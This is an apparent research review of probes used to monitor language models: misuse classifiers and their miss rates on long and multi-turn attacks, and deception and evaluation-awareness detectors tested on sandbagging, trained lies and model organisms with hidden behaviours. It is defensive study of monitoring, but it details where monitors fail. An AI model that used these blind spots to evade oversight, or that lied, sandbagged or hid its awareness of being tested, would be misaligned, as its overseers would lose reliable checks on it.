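To measure what a representation adds to a baseline, researchers can train one probe on both and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation, then compare their scores. Subtracting the score of a probe on the baseline alone from that of a probe on the representation alone can mislead. Suppose word identity alone predicts the part of speech 95% of the time, and a layer encodes only the ambiguous cases. A probe on that layer might score 30%, and a probe on both inputs 100%. Subtracting the separate scores gives −65 points, but the layer adds 5 points to the baseline.

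In ELMo, subtracting separate scores gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word itself already provided. In RoBERTa, another language model, part-of-speech information that the word doesn't provide persisted into deeper layers than separate probes suggested.

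Conditional probing accounts for the floor but not the ceiling, so when the data change, less informative data can look like a weaker representation. In the meta-analysis experiment, which used linear probes throughout, the gain for log S₁ fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the gain as a share of headroom stayed at 0.95. The gain alone would have suggested that the model's representation had lost nearly half its value.

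## Probes used to monitor models: what in-distribution tests miss

A monitoring probe has to work in conditions that ordinary tests leave out. Harmful requests are rare and developers have few real attacks to learn from, so they often train probes on examples written by experts or other models. Traffic also changes as users arrive from new products or paste in longer documents. The shortage of examples is worse for deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that researchers have no examples of the case that may matter most, a highly capable model that lies strategically about its goals. Researchers therefore have to test lie detectors on substitutes and extrapolate the results to that case.

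### Long inputs and the choice of probe design

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 prompts, which included 41 multi-turn attacks and no long inputs. They set thresholds on two validation sets, one of short attacks and one of ordinary short requests. All nine test sets differ from this data. For ordinary requests, the training prompts came from one Google product and the test prompts from another. The ordinary validation requests were unrelated to coding, while the ordinary test requests were all about coding. The long test inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens, and the multi-turn test attacks became malicious gradually.

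The table shows four of the nine error rates and the overall test error, which is a weighted average of all nine.

| Classifier | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless multi-turn security talk | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
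| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 9.8% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging over tokens explains the first row. A 50-token harmful passage makes up about 0.006% of a 900,000-token input, so it hardly affects the mean.

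An attention probe gives each token a learned weight, which helps much more in short prompts than in long ones. Suppose harmful tokens get 1,000 times the weight of ordinary ones. Fifty harmful tokens would then carry 99% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt, but only about 5% in a 900,000-token one. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but their main results show no false alarms and 88% of attacks missed.

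MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, uses the highest score of any token. Other tokens can't dilute this score, but a longer input has more chances to produce a stray high one. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold and tokens are independent, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts trigger a false alarm, compared with 59% of 900,000-token prompts. For further experiments, the team selected a compromise called the rolling attention probe, which computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The averaging reduces the effect of one stray token.

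A developer who could test only on short prompts would reasonably have deployed the attention probe, which misses seven out of eight long attacks. On the short test sets, the attention probe had a false alarm rate of 0.3% and missed 10.0% of attacks, while the rolling probe had a false alarm rate of 0.7% and missed 8.6%. With the team's weights, the attention probe is slightly better on these two sets. It also had a slightly higher median AUROC, 0.983 against 0.979, on nine academic datasets whose training and test data had the same distribution.

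Training on long inputs also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. It helped much less with multi-turn attacks, 29% of which still went undetected.

A probe's random initialisation affected its test error less than its design did. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the best validation score. This lowered test error by a median of 0.3 points, while the best design beat the mean-pooled linear probe by 3.9 points. For one design, the probe with the best validation score did slightly worse on the test sets than the median probe.

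### How one score weighs false alarms against misses

The team gives false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare in real traffic. False alarms on harmless security questions, which resemble attacks, get the lowest weight. The published test errors match the formula

test error = (50A + 5M + 2H) / 57

where A is the average false positive rate on the two sets of ordinary requests, M is the average miss rate on the five attack sets, and H is the average false positive rate on the two sets of harmless security questions.

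Missing every attack in one of the five sets adds only 1.75 points to this score, the same as a rise of four percentage points in false alarms on one set of ordinary requests. The attention probe's failure on long attacks therefore accounts for only 1.5 points of its score of 3.53.

The weights in the score can also change the ranking. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which also led to different thresholds. Under that version, the attention probe has a test error of 0.94% and beats Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has an error of 1.32%, even though the probe misses 92% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight because the miss rates were so high, and they publish both sets of results.

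### Pairing a probe with a language model

Given the rolling probe's error rates on short prompts, only about one in nine of its alarms would be correct if one prompt in a thousand were malicious. A language model can check the doubtful cases, but running one on every prompt costs over 10,000 times as much as running the probe.

The team therefore used two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and lets Gemini decide the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than either classifier alone, and a pairing could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The savings are much clearer than the size of the improvement, which is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and because the team identified the best settings from the test results.

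Pairing a probe with a language model doesn't help catch an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless, because the probe doesn't pass it on to the language model. If the first stage were a mean-pooled linear probe, most long attacks would probably be missed for this reason. Developers therefore still need to choose the probe design well, even when the second stage is a stronger classifier.

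### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Many deception probes follow a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model the same factual statements under two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for deception, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a probe with Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets, several of them from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on splits of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

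The 0.374 came from questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it knows. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

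The team then wrote 57 other pairs of system prompts and trained a probe on each. The best single probe, chosen with a small validation sample from three of the test datasets, averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. That figure is partly but not entirely luck, since the team used the same labels to choose the probes and to test them. When the team chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, that probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

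The wording of the system prompts explained 71% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Lies about a new subject are therefore a weak test of transfer. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography had a perfect AUROC on lies about science and history. But all the lies used the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

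The subspace experiment by Yoo and Skapars shows how much a probe's performance depends on labels from the new data. They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other datasets, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and reports that conceal insider trading. The table gives the AUROC for four ways of building the probe.

| Probe | Use of labels from the test dataset | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
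|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transferred probe | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the test dataset | To fit the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still come from the role-playing data, and the final score comes from examples that the search did not use. Yoo and Skapars call the result an upper bound on transfer. It estimates how well a probe with weights from the role-playing data could do if someone knew which components to keep. A greedy search can miss the best combination, so the true maximum may be higher. A developer preparing for an unknown kind of deception couldn't run the search,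 because they would have no labelled examples of it.

The language model was given only role-playing examples, so a developer could hope for the same gains but could not have predicted their size on a given dataset from the training data. Even the ordinary probe benefited from some outside information, because Yoo and Skapars read activations from a layer that earlier research had found best for transfer between domains.

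Knowing which components matter on the new data may not be enough either. Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on the test dataset, kept the components it weighted most heavily, and refitted their weights on the role-playing dataset. When tested on sandbagging, the refitted probe did worse than chance. Some components probably separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets, but with higher values for deceptive answers in one and for honest answers in the other.

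### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

Prompts elicit the lies in most of these datasets. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, also tested detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a trait that researchers want to study. The 13 organisms have hidden behaviours, such as assuming the user is female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. To make it likely that a denial was a lie and not a trained reflex, the team kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

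The table compares lies prompted in the base models with lies in the model organisms. The follow-up probe uses activations recorded as the model answers "did you lie?". The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions instead of activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
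|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank trained lies equally well, but the second is much more useful at its threshold. The first has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, so its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by only four percentage points, compared with 30 points for the second, which scores 0.65. The team set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers would raise an alarm, and for the first probe that threshold worked poorly on the organisms' answers.

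A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its advantage came from the team having selected for beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

To test whether training had caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the instructions behind the gender organisms to a model that had not been fine-tuned. The first probe was still at chance (AUROC 0.68), so it fails on this kind of lie even when the lie comes from a prompt. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused that probe's decline. All the detectors had the advantage of being retrained on each organism.

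A small detail in how a threshold is set can also change a study's main result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using individual token scores, not the average score for each response as the paper described. When they corrected this, detection on the role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low, so its real false alarm rate was probably above 1%. The error would not have affected AUROC.

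Wrong labels may explain some poor results. Kretschmar and colleagues found near-chance balanced accuracy in many parts of Liars' Bench. In one part, which tests whether models give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful, an automated check by a language model disagreed with 34% of the "lying" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones in the Llama-3.3-70B samples. Some of these disagreements may be errors in the check.

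### A probe built on one model and used on another

Training a new probe each time developers update a model requires new labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that were built on one model and applied unchanged to a fine-tuned version. The detectors were meant to identify when the model recognises that it is being tested. Models increasingly recognise this without mentioning it in their reasoning, so researchers usually have no correct labels for individual prompts.

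To create labels, the team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they think they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. On HarmBench, the sign appeared in 5% of answers normally, in 94% when the system prompt described an evaluation, and in none when the prompt denied it.

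Donnelly and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on activations recorded before the sign appears. The first was a set of ten linear probes, six trained on passages where the base model's reasoning mentioned being tested and four built from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment. The second, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The third, an activation oracle, is a copy of the model that answers questions about an activation. The team chose the probes' layers using the base model and then froze them.

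The table gives AUROC for predicting the sign from the last token before the reasoning starts. It includes the best trained probe, a probe built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, and the best version of every other method.

| Test set | Trained probe | Contrast probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
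| EvalAwareBench (cues that suggest a test) | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (cues that suggest a test) | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| **Median** | **0.661** | **0.485** | **0.717** | **0.632** |

The BBH scores are not very informative, because the prompt's first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527, 0.477, 0.657 and 0.562. These are also the best results from a larger set, because the team chose the token position and the version of each method after seeing the test scores.

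As a check on the probes, the team applied the same layer selection to 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. The 95th percentile of these directions' scores on each of the four test sets had a median of 0.692, higher than the trained probe's 0.661. This comparison is slightly harsh on the probe because a different unrelated direction can score highest on each test set. Still, the probe's overall score is not clearly better than what a search among irrelevant directions could produce.

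A direction that changes a behaviour when a researcher adds it to a model's activations can still be a poor detector of that behaviour. Adding the contrast probe's direction raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5% to 41%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. On WildChat, adding the direction raised the share from 15% to 38% and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9%, but the probe predicted the sign there no better than chance.

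The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of altering the model, because the prompts and the meaning of the label changed too. The sign mostly follows cues that a prompt is a test question, such as a multiple-choice format. It was slightly less common on prompts where the base model had commented on the user's intention to test it. A probe that correctly detects suspicion about the user's intentions could therefore still score badly. Training a probe on the altered model with the sign as its label would help show whether the information is present in a form a probe can use.

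### What silence from a detector is worth

An operator can find false alarms by reviewing the alarms a probe raises, but usually has no reason to examine the prompts that raised none, so missed attacks can go unnoticed. On the long inputs, the attention probe raised no false alarms on harmless requests but missed 88% of the attacks. An operator who reviewed only its alarms would think it worked very well.

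How reassuring silence should be depends on the true positive rate for the kind of behaviour that actually occurs. Let π be the prior probability that a model is lying, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Then

P(lying | no alarm) = π(1 − T) / [π(1 − T) + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

Suppose the prior probability of lying (π) is 10% and the false positive rate (F) stays at 1%. Cooney and colleagues' figures for the first probe then imply a true positive rate (T) of about 71% on prompted lies and 5% on trained ones. When the probe raises no flag, the probability of lying falls from 10% to about 3% for prompted lies, but only to 9.6% for trained ones. An operator who has tested the probe only on prompted lies would use the 3% figure, even if the model's lies came from training.

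Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other auditing tools. Operators can test a misuse probe by running known attacks, including long and multi-turn ones, through the live system and counting how many it flags. They cannot test a probe for strategic deception this way because they have no confirmed examples.
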